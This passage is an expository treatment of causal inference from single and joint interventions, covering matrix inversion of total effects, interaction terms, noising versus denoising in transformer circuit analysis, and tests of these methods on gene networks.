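The necessity result covers only what covariances can establish. If the noise terms are non-Gaussian and independent, the data carry more information and fewer experiments are enough. LiNGAM needs no experiments for an acyclic system. With loops, observational data leave several candidate systems. For the two genes, one alternative has X raising Y by 2.5 and Y raising X by 2. Sharifian, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2025), in *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models*, prove that adding an experiment on one variable to the observational data identifies all the direct causes of that variable and their weights. In their simulations, a few interventions, each chosen using the earlier results, recovered the whole graph.

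### What joint interventions save

A researcher who can set many variables at once needs far fewer experiments. With six variables, four experiments satisfy the pair condition:

| Experiment | Variables set |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 6 |

Each variable is set in two experiments, and no two variables are set in the same two. So for any ordered pair, some experiment sets the first variable and leaves the second free. The same design works for larger numbers of variables. Hyttinen and colleagues note that K well-chosen experiments are enough for up to "K choose K/2" variables, the number of ways to pick half of the experiments. Ten experiments are enough for 252 variables, and 18 are enough for 48,620, which is more than the 32,768 features in one of the Pythia-70M autoencoders.

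Setting many variables in each experiment reduces the number of experiments but can increase the number of runs. With 252 variables, each of the ten experiments sets 126 of them. Separating their effects requires varying them independently over at least 126 runs per experiment, or at least 1,260 runs in all. A network's response to a given input contains no noise, so setting the variables one at a time takes only 252 runs on that input, plus one with nothing changed. Setting variables jointly is more attractive in noisy systems. Hyttinen and colleagues report that setting more variables at once gives more accurate estimates from the same total number of samples.

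In either case, joint interventions identify nothing further about the direct effects. Once the pair condition holds, only one matrix B fits, so an experiment that set every variable but one would just confirm a row of B.

### Wrong effects that fit together

Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, prove that any list stating a linear total effect for every pair of variables fits exactly one linear model, provided that the effects all respect a common causal order. The model's direct effects come from the same inversion, B = I − T⁻¹. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros above it always has an inverse, whatever numbers are below the diagonal, so even a list of invented effects yields a coherent model.

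The results of setting one variable and reading another cannot be checked against each other the way covariances can. Suppose a faulty experiment measures the effect of A on C as −0.2 instead of 0.7. The inversion returns a direct effect of −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6, and nothing indicates an error. By contrast, a covariance of −0.4 for the same pair implied a negative variance, which is impossible.

Jahn and Janzing propose checking a list of stated effects against observational data. Any correlation that these effects don't explain must come from hidden common causes, or confounding. They argue that the model of all the variables should normally need less confounding than the separate models of each pair, because it includes common causes that the pairwise models leave out. For example, if A causes both B and C, A is hidden in a model of B and C alone. Their compatibility score measures confounding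 as the square of the unexplained covariance, and subtracts the total for the full model from the total for the pairs. A negative score means the full model needs more confounding than the pairs, which is evidence against the list.

Their example has three variables, each with variance 1 and each correlated at 0.5 with the other two. Someone claims that X₁ raises X₂ by 0.5, X₁ raises X₃ by 0.5 and X₂ raises X₃ by 0.5. Taken pair by pair, these claims fully explain every correlation without confounding. The inversion then gives X₁ a direct effect on X₃ of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. As a common cause, X₁ contributes 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to the covariance of X₂ and X₃, on top of the 0.5 from the claimed effect of X₂ on X₃. The model predicts a covariance of 0.625, but the observed covariance is 0.5, so the model needs hidden confounding of −0.125 to match the data. The score is 0 − 0.125² ≈ −0.016.

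In the running example, only B and C contribute to the score. Their covariance is 1.06, of which the effect of B on C explains 0.82. The pair model leaves 0.24 unexplained and the full model leaves nothing, so the score is 0.24² ≈ 0.06. (Jahn and Janzing first rescale the variables to unit variance, which makes it 0.02.) Entering −0.2 for the effect of A on C leaves 0.72 unexplained in the full model and lowers the score to −0.46, which reveals the error. Smaller errors go undetected if the other two effects are right, since any value between 0.4 and 1.0 for the effect of A on C then gives a positive score.

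A correct list of effects can also get a negative score. If a hidden common cause gave the noise in B and C a covariance of −0.2, it would nearly cancel the 0.24 that A contributes. The pair model would then leave only 0.04 unexplained, less than the full model's 0.2. Jahn and Janzing consider such cancellations unlikely in large systems. They prove that the expected score is positive for random models whose direct effects average zero and are independent of one another and of the noise. In their simulations, the share of lists with positive scores fell steadily as they added errors, and the score separated good lists from bad ones better in larger and denser systems.

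For a network, the check takes almost no extra work because ordinary runs supply the covariances. The estimated effects can still be wrong when the score is positive. A stronger test is to use them to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

### Predicting a double intervention

Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson (2014), in *Estimating the Effect of Joint Interventions from Observational Data*, give the formula for acyclic linear systems. When a researcher sets both A and B, each unit of A changes C by

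(effect of A on C) − (effect of A on B) × (effect of B on C)

where all three are total effects from single interventions. The formula is the same whichever variable comes first, because the product is zero if B is not downstream of A. As with the inversion, the noise can have any distribution.

The effect of one variable on another can still be indirect when a third variable is also set. Nandy and colleagues work through a system of six variables in which X₁ affects X₆ by four routes, three of which pass through X₂. The effect of X₁ on X₆ is 1.49 when they set X₁ alone. The effect of X₁ on X₂ is 1.25 and that of X₂ on X₆ is 0.4, so the formula gives X₁ an effect of 1.49 − 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.99 on X₆ in an experiment that sets both X₁ and X₂. This effect is indirect because the remaining route runs through X₃. They also tried to estimate it from observational data by regressing X₆ on X₁ together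 with every subset of the other four variables, but none of the 16 regressions gave 0.99.

For a larger set J of variables, the proofs in the supplementary material by Hyttinen and colleagues contain a general formula. The effects on a variable u are

T_uJ (T_JJ)⁻¹

where T_uJ lists the total effects of the variables in J on u, and T_JJ contains their total effects on one another. The inverse prevents the calculation from counting a path twice when it runs through several of the variables. In a linear system, therefore, single interventions predict not only every double intervention but every joint one. Hyttinen and colleagues used this relation to predict double gene knockouts in simulated data.

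### Serial overlap

The same formula explains why two ablations can appear to interact in a system where all effects are additive. On an input where A is 1 and the noise in B and C is zero, B is 0.8 and C is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The researcher ablates A, B or both by setting them to zero.

| Ablation | Value of B | Value of C | Fall in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
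| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The separate falls in C add up to 1.1, but ablating both features lowers C by only 0.7. The interaction is therefore −0.4, even though the system is exactly linear. Ablating A already reduces B to zero, so ablating B as well has no further effect, and adding the separate effects counts the path A → B → C twice. This double counting, called serial overlap, arises whenever one of the changed variables is upstream of the other and both affect the output.

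The overlap is the change in A times the effect of A on B times the effect of B on C, or 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. It is the same whatever value the researcher sets B to. If the researcher sets B to 0.4 instead of zero, ablating A still lowers C by 0.7, changing B alone lowers it by 0.2, and making both changes lowers it by 0.5. The interaction is again 0.5 − (0.7 + 0.2) = −0.4.

An interaction is therefore poor evidence of nonlinearity until the researcher has subtracted the overlap. Subtracting it requires knowing the effect of A on B, which an experiment that reads only the output does not measure. Nandy and colleagues suggest estimating the interaction between two genes as the difference between the predicted effect of a double knockout and the combined effects of the two single knockouts. In their linear model, that difference is entirely serial overlap.

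Shifting the variables instead of setting them also avoids the problem. Hyttinen and colleagues describe "soft" interventions, which add an outside influence to a variable but leave its usual causes in place. Adding a fixed vector to a network's activations, a common way of steering a model, works like this. Suppose a researcher subtracts 1 from A and 0.8 from B. A falls to zero, which brings B to zero, and B's own shift then lowers it to −0.8. C ends at −0.4, a fall of 1.1, which is the sum of the separate effects, 0.7 and 0.4. In a linear system, shifts have no serial overlap, so any interaction between them is a sign of nonlinearity. The drawback is that shifts can produce values that a sparse autoencoder feature might never take, such as the negative value of B here.

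### How measurement error passes through the inverse

The inversion is exact only for exact inputs. The estimated direct effect of A on C is the measured effect of A on C minus the product of two other measured effects, so it inherits errors from all three. If the measurement errors are small, the error in the direct effect is approximately

(error for A on C) − 0.5 × (error for A on B) − 0.8 × (error for B on C)

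Suppose the three errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error in the direct effect then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(1 + 0.25 + 0.64) ≈ 0.07. That is 23% of the true value of 0.3, compared with 7% of 0.7 for the total effect. The relative error is larger for the direct effect because the inversion makes the absolute error somewhat larger and the direct effect is smaller than the total effect.

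In general, if E is the matrix of errors in T, the errors in B are approximately (I − B)E(I − B). The error in the direct effect of one variable on another grows with the number and strength of the arrows leaving the first and entering the second. If the first has ten direct effects and the second has ten direct causes, all of strength 0.3, the standard deviation of the error can grow by a factor of up to 1.9. A few variables with many strong connections can make much of the graph uncertain.

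Random error also adds many weak arrows to the graph, because an estimate of a missing effect is almost never exactly zero. If 16 ordered features have no arrows between them, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still report about six arrows among the 120 pairs.

Errors in a consistent direction can make a researcher infer an arrow that does not exist. Without the arrow from A to C, the total effects are 0.8 from A to B, 0.5 from B to C and 0.4 from A to C. Suppose every measurement is a fifth too small, which could happen if each intervention changed only part of what the feature represents. The researcher then measures 0.64, 0.4 and 0.32, and calculates a direct effect of 0.32 − 0.64 × 0.4 = 0.064 from A to C. Both factors in the product are too small, so the product shrinks by more than the total effect does. Repeating the experiments would not correct the error and would make the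 researcher more confident in the false arrow.

Extra experiments help with random error. The algorithm of Hyttinen and colleagues treats each measured effect as an equation in the unknown direct effects and looks for the values that best fit all the equations together. They tested it on simulated systems of ten recorded variables, using one observational data set and ten experiments that each set one variable. With enough samples, the algorithm identified most of the arrows correctly, even in systems with loops and five hidden variables. A method that assumed there were no loops or hidden variables did better on small samples from systems without either. On systems with loops or hidden variables, its results tended to get worse as the samples grew, because it added arrows to explain correlations it could not otherwise fit.

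### Omitted variables

The pair condition lets a researcher leave a variable unrecorded in some experiments, provided that others cover it. But if a variable appears in no experiment, the inversion can report effects that pass through it as direct. If the researcher never considers B, the only experiments are those on A and C. They give a total effect of 0.7 from A to C, and the inversion reports all of it as direct because no third variable is included. Even if there were no arrow from A to C, the inversion would report the 0.4 effect through B as direct.

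Hyttinen and colleagues show that this holds generally for linear models. When a model omits some variables, every path that runs from one remaining variable to another through the omitted ones becomes part of an arrow between the two. In one of their examples, an effect of −0.7 becomes −1.34 because the path through an omitted variable adds −0.64. An effect is therefore direct only relative to a particular list of variables. Adding B to the list would reduce the arrow from A to C from 0.7 to 0.3, even though the network itself would be unchanged.

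Omitting a common cause does less harm. If A is omitted, setting B and reading C still gives the correct effect of 0.5, whereas regressing C on B in observational data gives 0.65. The influence of A appears as a covariance of 0.24 between the noise terms of B and C, but does not create an arrow.

Graphs of a network's features are nearly always incomplete, because autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained and researchers usually study only a small selection of the features they find. An arrow between two selected features represents all the routes between them that avoid the other selected features, including routes through the unexplained part of the activations.

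How much this matters depends on what the graph is for. Hyttinen and colleagues prove that the smaller model correctly predicts every experiment on the variables it retains, so a researcher who wants to know what ablating A does to C can use the arrow of 0.7. But the arrow would mislead someone trying to stop A from influencing C, because most of that influence passes through B, which is not in the graph.

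## What pairs miss when effects are not linear

In a linear system, the effects of single interventions predict the result of every joint intervention, because changing one variable by a given amount has the same effect whatever values the others take. In a nonlinear system, changing three features together can have a large effect even if changing any one or two of them has none.

### Single, pairwise and higher-order terms

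Let Δ(S) be the fall in a network's output when a researcher ablates every feature in the set S. For one feature, the single term I(A) is just Δ(A). For two features, there is also a pairwise term, which is whatever the single effects leave unexplained:

I(A, B) = Δ(A, B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Three features have three single terms, three pairwise terms and one three-way term:

I(A, B, C) = Δ(A, B, C) − Δ(A, B) − Δ(A, C) − Δ(B, C) + Δ(A) + Δ(B) + Δ(C)

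The pattern continues for larger sets. Δ(S) is the sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of S, and each term is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Δ(R)

where the sum runs over the non-empty subsets R of T, and |T| is the number of features in T. This is the Möbius decomposition, which Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, apply to transformer components. It is exact for any network because it only rewrites one list of numbers as another list of the same length. Sixteen features have 65,535 terms. Single and double ablations determine 136 of them, and a prediction from pairs treats the other 65,399 as zero.

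Suppose A and B are both active, and the output is 1 as long as at least one of them is. Ablating either one alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is still active. Ablating both lowers it to 0. The single terms are therefore 0 and the pairwise term is 1. A researcher who ablated only one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Now suppose three features are active and any one of them is enough to produce the full output. Every single and double ablation leaves at least one feature active, so none of these six ablations changes the output. Only ablating all three lowers it, so the whole effect is in the three-way term. If k features can replace one another in this way, the effect first appears when a researcher ablates all k, so no fixed limit on how many features are ablated together can reveal such effects in every network. Testing all triples would take 560 ablations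 for 16 active features and about 5.9 trillion for a dictionary of 32,768 features.

The table compares this case with three others. In each, ablating all three features lowers the output by 1.

| The output needs | Each single ablation | Each double ablation | Three-way term | Triple ablation as predicted from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sum of equal shares | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| any one of the three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
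| any two of the three | 0 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Predictions from pairs can be too high as well as too low. When the output needs two of the three features, each pair accounts for a fall of 1, so adding up the three pairs predicts a fall of 3.

A linear chain A → B → C → output, with every weight equal to 1, would also produce the last row, because breaking the chain anywhere stops the signal. The chain's pairwise and three-way terms come entirely from serial overlap.

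A redundant feature's effect may also show up on other inputs. If some text activates A but not B or C, ablating A on that text lowers the output from 1 to 0. Single ablations miss the redundancy completely only if the features are always active together on the inputs the researcher uses.

### Noising and denoising

Ablation starts from a working network and removes something. A researcher can also start from a run without the behaviour and try to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these two directions noising and denoising. Both use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces an activation with its value from the corrupted prompt, to test whether the clean value is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising is the reverse, and tests whether inserting the clean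 value into a run on the corrupted prompt is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

If effects simply add up, the two directions give the same answer. They can differ when a component C combines the outputs of A and B in another way:

| C computes | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | breaks the behaviour | has no effect |
| A OR B | has no effect | restores the behaviour |
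| A + B | removes A's share | restores A's share |

Denoising A alone cannot restore an AND of A and B because B still has its corrupted value. For an OR of the two, B's clean value is enough to keep the output intact when only A is noised.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. When the corrupted prompt is random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because neither the head's output nor the embedding of "Peace" is enough alone. The neuron's clean value is enough because it reflects everything upstream.

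Denoising can find an OR of three features, which double ablation cannot. Restoring any one of the features brings the output back, so three runs that each restore one feature are enough.

Most methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, rely on noising. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove that noising finds all the inputs to AND and additive nodes but can miss inputs to OR nodes, while denoising finds all the inputs to OR and additive nodes but can miss inputs to AND nodes. They therefore run both searches. A connection that only noising finds is an input to an AND node, one that only denoising finds is an input to an OR node, and one that both find is an input to an additive node. If the two searches aren't equally sensitive, some additive connections are mistaken for inputs to AND or OR nodes.

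These results apply to nodes that are purely AND, OR or additive. A node that needs any two of three inputs is none of these. Noising one input leaves two in place and denoising one restores only one, so single patches have no effect in either direction. If a node needs any three of five inputs, even double patches have no effect.

### A backup that looks irrelevant

Some transformers contain backup components, which contribute little until another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of these as OR gates. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a component that does nothing if researchers examine components one at a time in the intact network.

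Their proof constructs an example. Let q be 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when the researcher has removed it. Let b be the activation of the backup, and let w be the contribution that the primary component normally makes to the output:

output = base + [q + (1 − q)b] w

An irrelevant component n has the same activation as the backup, namely 1, but does not appear in the formula.

While the primary component is present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the derivative of the output with respect to b, (1 − q)w, is zero. The backup and the irrelevant component n have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect, so any score based on these three quantities is equal for both. An attribution graph built from derivatives would leave both out. Once the researcher removes the primary component, the backup supplies all of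 w. Ablating the backup then removes w from the output, while ablating n still changes nothing.

The proposition covers only information about one component at a time. The bracket equals q + b − qb, which is OR when q and b are 0 or 1. Its mixed second derivative, which measures how the effect of b changes with q, is −1 even in the intact network. A researcher who measured mixed second derivatives for pairs of components could therefore tell the backup from the irrelevant component without removing anything.

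Gong and colleagues instead ablate each candidate twice, once with the primary set S in place and once with S removed. For a candidate u, the change in its effect is

Δ(S and u) − Δ(S) − Δ(u) = Σ I(R and u)

where the sum runs over the non-empty subsets R of S. The change therefore includes every pairwise and higher-order term that links u to members of S, without the researcher having to measure each one. Scoring 100 candidates takes 202 evaluations, however many components S contains.

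This requires a good guess about S. In the example where any one of three features is enough, removing A and B together reveals C, but removing A alone doesn't. Terms with opposite signs can also cancel in the sum. But real backups are rarely perfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablating the primary component alone still had a measurable effect.

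### Models that only a joint intervention can distinguish

Sometimes even complete data from observations and single interventions cannot predict the effect of a joint intervention. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) proves this with two models of binary variables.

Model 1: Y = A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ C ∧ U

Model 2: Y = A₂ ∧ C ∧ U

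Both models: A₁ = C and A₂ = A₁ ∧ C ∧ V

C is a hidden common cause. C, U and V are independent, and each is 1 with probability p.

The models differ only in whether Y depends directly on A₁, so they give different values of Y only when A₁ is 0 and A₂, C and U are all 1. That never happens without intervention, because A₁ copies C. Setting A₁ to 0 also makes A₂ 0, so Y is 0 in both models. Setting A₂ to 1 leaves A₁ equal to C, so A₁ cannot be 0 while C is 1. The models therefore agree on all observations and all single interventions.

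If the researcher sets A₁ to 0 and A₂ to 1 together, Y is never 1 in Model 1. In Model 2, Y is 1 whenever C and U are both 1, which has probability p², or 25% if p is 0.5. *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* (Saengkyongam and Silva, 2020) earlier gave a similar pair of models, for which the corresponding probabilities are 0 and p.

Researchers can rerun a network on the same input with and without an intervention, but this would not help here. If the text determines C, U and V, the two models give the same output on every text under any one intervention, because no one intervention produces the combination of values on which the models disagree.

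The same problem can prevent a researcher from choosing the best action. *Noisy-OR Models with Latent Confounding* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) gives an example in which the goal is to make X₃ equal 1 as often as possible. Setting X₁ alone to 1 achieves this 32% of the time, compared with 46% for setting it to 0, and the results for X₂ are the same. Setting both to 0 therefore looks best, and it achieves the goal 50% of the time. But two models fit all the observations and single interventions, and setting both to 1 achieves the goal 47.2% of the time in one model and 60% in the other.

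The number of variables a researcher must set at once can grow with the size of the system. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, shows that if hidden common causes are possible and effects can take any form, some graphs over N variables imply the same independences in every experiment that sets at most N − 2 variables. With 16 features, a researcher might need to set 15 at once. The result concerns independence tests, but Eberhardt conjectures that it also holds for researchers who use all the information in the data, while acknowledging that such cases may be rare in practice.

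Eberhardt also gives an example of a direct effect that no experiment on the observed variables can detect, because it appears only when the hidden variables are held fixed too. The exclusive-or of a feature and a hidden fair coin behaves the same way, since the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value the feature is set to. In a network, the effect can be detected if the input determines the coin, because rerunning the same input with the feature changed flips the result every time.

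### When single interventions are enough

Restricting the form of the effects can make single interventions sufficient again, and the restriction does not have to be linearity. Hyttinen and colleagues prove this for on-off variables that follow a "noisy-OR" model, in which each active cause has its own independent chance of switching on the effect. Suppose setting a cause to 1 raises the probability of its effect from 0.2 to 0.6. The cause has succeeded in half of the cases in which the effect would otherwise have been off:

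(0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

The researcher excludes indirect routes by looking only at cases where all the intermediate variables happen to be off. Observational data, plus experiments that satisfy the pair condition, then determine every arrow and its strength.

The theorem allows hidden common causes of any kind, as long as the observed variables don't affect them. But each cause must act separately, which rules out AND. The chance that one variable switches on another must also be strictly between 0 and 1, which rules out a feature that always activates another. In simulations with 1,000 samples per experiment, a fast version of the method missed about 20% of the arrows, most of them weak or supported by few usable samples.

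Kekić and colleagues prove a theorem for outcomes that are sums:

Y = f₁(A₁, C₁) + f₂(A₂, C₂) + … + U

Each function f can be as nonlinear as it likes, but it can involve only one action and that action's own hidden cause. The actions may affect one another in any acyclic way. For two actions, their decomposition gives a simple formula, in which "do" marks a value that the researcher sets and the other values are merely recorded:

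E[Y | do(a₁, a₂)] = E[Y | do(a₁), a₂] + E[Y | a₁, do(a₂)] − E[Y | a₁, a₂]

The first average on the right contains the true contribution of A₁ and a confounded contribution of A₂. The second contains a confounded contribution of A₁ and the true contribution of A₂. Subtracting the observational average from their sum removes both confounded contributions and leaves the two true ones. For K actions, the researcher adds K such averages and subtracts K − 1 times the observational one. The experiments must record all the actions together with the outcome, so records of one pair at a time are not enough.

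The actions must also take the same combinations of values in every kind of experiment, and no hidden cause may affect two actions. The impossibility example violates the first condition as well as additivity, because A₁ = 0 with A₂ = 1 never occurs naturally. Features of a network probably violate the second, since French text can activate many features at once.

Holding the input fixed avoids the problem of shared causes. Suppose A₁ comes before A₂, and the researcher sets A₁ to a₁ on a particular input and finds that A₂ changes to a₂′. If the output is additive on that input, then

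Y(a₁, a₂) = Y(set A₁ to a₁) − Y(set A₂ to a₂′) + Y(set A₂ to a₂)

The subtraction removes serial overlap, even if the separate effects are nonlinear. Each of the three runs on the right sets a single feature. Hidden causes are the same in every run, so they cannot distort the comparison.

Additivity is plausible for what late components write directly to the next-token scores, because those scores are a sum apart from normalization. That justification doesn't cover features whose effects pass through further attention and MLP layers. A weaker assumption allows interactions and shared hidden causes within groups of actions but not between groups. The researcher then needs one joint experiment per group, so 16 features in four groups would need four experiments. This helps only if the researcher knows which features belong together.

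Kekić and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated systems with five actions. Its errors were close to those of a model trained directly on joint interventions, but it needed more than ten times as much data to reach similar accuracy.

Saengkyongam and Silva allow the actions to interact in any way but require the noise to be additive and Gaussian. Each variable is an arbitrary function of its causes plus a noise term, and the noise terms may be correlated in any pattern. The researcher must know the causal graph, which must be acyclic.

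For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = X₁X₂ + U. A hidden common cause gives U a covariance of 0.2 with X₁. Setting X₁ to 2 and X₂ to 3 gives an average Y of 6. But when the variables take these values without intervention, the average is 6.4, because U averages 0.4 when X₁ is 2.

The researcher can measure this 0.4 with single interventions. If they set X₁ to 2, the average Y is 0, because X₂ is as often negative as positive. If they instead set X₂ to random values from its usual distribution and select the cases where X₁ is 2, the average Y is 0.4. The difference is due to confounding, and subtracting it from 6.4 gives the correct answer. With Gaussian noise, this correction is a linear function of the other noise terms, so a few covariances are enough to calculate it for every combination of values.

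The average of Y in either experiment is zero whatever value the researcher sets, so the researcher cannot detect the product X₁X₂ from these averages alone. The researcher must also record the other variable, which still varies. The theorem allows hidden causes, and a transformer's layer order rules out loops and many possible arrows. But a sparse autoencoder feature is zero on most tokens, which makes it hard to describe as a smooth function plus Gaussian noise.

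### How curvature limits an interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead study how large an interaction can be. They consider one component of a transformer and its bypass, meaning everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream without going through that component. The interaction between the two is the effect of restoring both from a corrupted run, minus the sum of the effects of restoring each alone. It equals the component's noising effect minus its denoising effect, so it is 1 for an AND and −1 for an OR.

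Let δ_M be the difference between the component's output on the clean and corrupted prompts, and δ_B the same difference for the bypass. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the output the researcher measures. Combining the clean or corrupted component with the clean or corrupted bypass gives four runs, whose residual streams are the corners of a parallelogram. If Ψ is smooth, then

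|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest second derivative of Ψ)

The bars around each δ denote its length. The second derivative measures curvature, and its largest value means its maximum size over all directions and all points in the parallelogram. The interaction is the change in the component's effect when the bypass moves from its corrupted to its clean value. Integrating the second derivative over both movements gives this change exactly, and the bound follows.

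The interaction is zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of moving each one add up within the parallelogram, as they do when Ψ is linear there. Strong nonlinearity outside the parallelogram does not affect the interaction.

Small patches are safer because the bound on the interaction multiplies two displacements. If a corrupted prompt halves both and the curvature stays the same, the bound falls to a quarter while the component's own effect only roughly halves, so the interaction becomes smaller relative to the effect. Moving only the component's activation halfway toward its corrupted value helps less because the bypass displacement stays the same, and the interaction and the effect shrink in about the same proportion.

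The bound is more useful for understanding when interactions are small than for measuring them, because the largest curvature over a region of a large network is difficult to find, while four runs give the interaction directly. The bound also requires smoothness, so it doesn't apply to networks with ReLU units, which have kinks. For example, max(0, m + b − 1) computes AND for inputs of 0 and 1, so its interaction is 1, but its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. The bound does apply to smooth activation functions such as GeLU and SiLU, which many language models use.

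Small patches also reveal less about interactions. Take the smooth version of OR, m + b − mb, with both inputs at 1. Reducing either input alone has no effect, so the single effects add up to zero. Reducing both by 0.1 lowers the output by only 0.01, which is close to that sum, but reducing both to zero lowers it by 1.

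## Tests of the method on gene networks

Any smooth system responds almost linearly to small enough changes, so inverting a matrix of total effects should still recover the direct effects approximately. Biologists have relied on this since the early 2000s. They disturb a cell's genes one at a time, measure how the other genes respond, and invert the matrix of responses. Gene networks are a hard test of the method because they contain feedback, hidden causes and nonlinear responses, and the measurements are noisy.

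### Modular response analysis

The standard version is modular response analysis, which Mekedem, Ravel and Colinge (2022) describe in *Application of modular response analysis to medium- to large-size biological systems*. It assumes that the activities x of the genes change over time according to

dx/dt = f(x, p)

The experimenter doesn't need to know the function f, as long as it is smooth. Each gene has one parameter in p that the experimenter can alter, for instance by partly silencing the gene.

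1. Let the cells settle into a steady state and measure every gene.
2. Perturb one gene, wait for a new steady state, and record the percentage change in every gene.
3. Repeat this for each gene and collect the changes in a matrix R of global responses.
4. Invert R with the formula for linear systems with feedback.

The last step gives the local responses, which are direct effects on a percentage scale. The formula divides each row of the inverse by its diagonal entry, which cancels the strength of each perturbation, so the experimenter doesn't have to know it.

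The calculation treats each gene's response as proportional to the changes in its causes, which is accurate only close to the original steady state. Suppose three genes obey B = 0.5 + 0.5A and C = B², so that A affects C only through B, and all three start at 1. An experimenter lowers A or B by h and divides each response by h.

| h | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on C | Effect of A on C | Inferred direct effect of A on C |
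|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full knockout) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.975 | 0.025 |

The true direct effect is zero, and the false one shrinks in proportion to h. But noise causes larger errors in the effect per unit when the perturbation is small. If the reading of C is off by 0.02, the effect per unit is off by 0.02 in a full knockout and by 0.2 when h is 0.1, which is eight times the false effect of 0.025.

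Thomaseth, Fey and colleagues (2018) studied this trade-off in *Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods on Modular Response*. They simulated two signalling pathways of three proteins each and added realistic noise 10,000 times. The global responses were about as variable as the readings, but the local responses had heavy tails, with most estimates close together and a few very wrong. This happens because calculating the local responses involves inverting a matrix, which means dividing by a determinant that noise can push close to zero. Lowering each protein by 80% gave a much narrower spread than lowering it by 25%. In the more nonlinear pathway, large perturbations also biased the estimates, and repeating the experiment didn't remove the bias. Thomaseth and colleagues still recommend large perturbations because they make inferring the wrong arrows less likely.

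Most applications of the method have involved fewer than ten genes or proteins. Mekedem and colleagues applied it to as many as 938 genes and compared it with three methods that use only the statistical dependence between pairs of genes. On simulated networks, plain inversion did no better than these three methods, but it did better than all of them when combined with a pruning rule that favours entries that stand out from the rest of their row and column.

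For real cells, Mekedem and colleagues scored each method against STRING, a database of known associations between genes or proteins. STRING is incomplete, and because it does not record direction, the scores cannot show whether the arrows point the right way. When genes were partly silenced, inversion with pruning clearly beat two of the three rival methods and roughly tied with the third. Its advantage was smaller with full knockouts. Mekedem and colleagues suggest that full knockouts may be too strong for the linear approximation to hold, but the knockout data also covered far fewer genes, which could be another reason.

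### A sparse inverse for 788 genes

With hundreds of genes, the measured matrix may have no usable inverse. Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues address this with inverse sparse regression (inspre) in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure* (2025). Their 2023 preprint, *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on the regulatory network* (Brown, Morris and colleagues), gives the details.

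The data come from Perturb-seq, an experiment in which a CRISPR guide molecule lowers the activity of one gene in each cell and sequencing then measures the activity of the others. If a guide lowers gene i by 2 units and gene j falls by 1, the estimated total effect of i on j is 0.5. Inspre collects these estimates in a matrix R̂ and looks for two matrices U and V that minimize

½ ‖W ∘ (R̂ − U)‖² + λ Σ |Vᵢⱼ|, subject to VU = I

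where the sum leaves out the diagonal. The first term keeps U close to the measured effects, and the weights in W make the uncertain measurements count for less. The second term pushes the entries of V, the inverse of U, toward zero. Since a zero in V is a missing arrow, the method trades a slightly worse fit for a graph with fewer arrows, and λ sets the rate of exchange.

This can remove the false arrow of 0.064 from A to C that appeared in the chain A → B → C when every measurement was a fifth too small. Changing the measured effects from 0.64, 0.4 and 0.32 to 0.67, 0.43 and 0.29 reduces it to almost zero. But the other two arrows remain too weak, and the same change would remove a real arrow of 0.064 just as easily.

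Brown and colleagues tested inspre on simulated networks of 50 variables in 64 settings, with and without loops and hidden common causes. When both loops and hidden causes were present, inspre outperformed six other methods by a large margin, even with weak interventions. This was expected, because most of those methods assume that there are no loops or hidden causes. More surprisingly, inspre also had the highest precision (the share of reported arrows that are real) when there were none, averaged over the other settings. It ran in seconds, while comparable methods took up to ten hours. It missed many arrows when both the direct effects and the interventions were weak. All the simulated systems were linear, so the tests do not show how inspre handles nonlinear effects.

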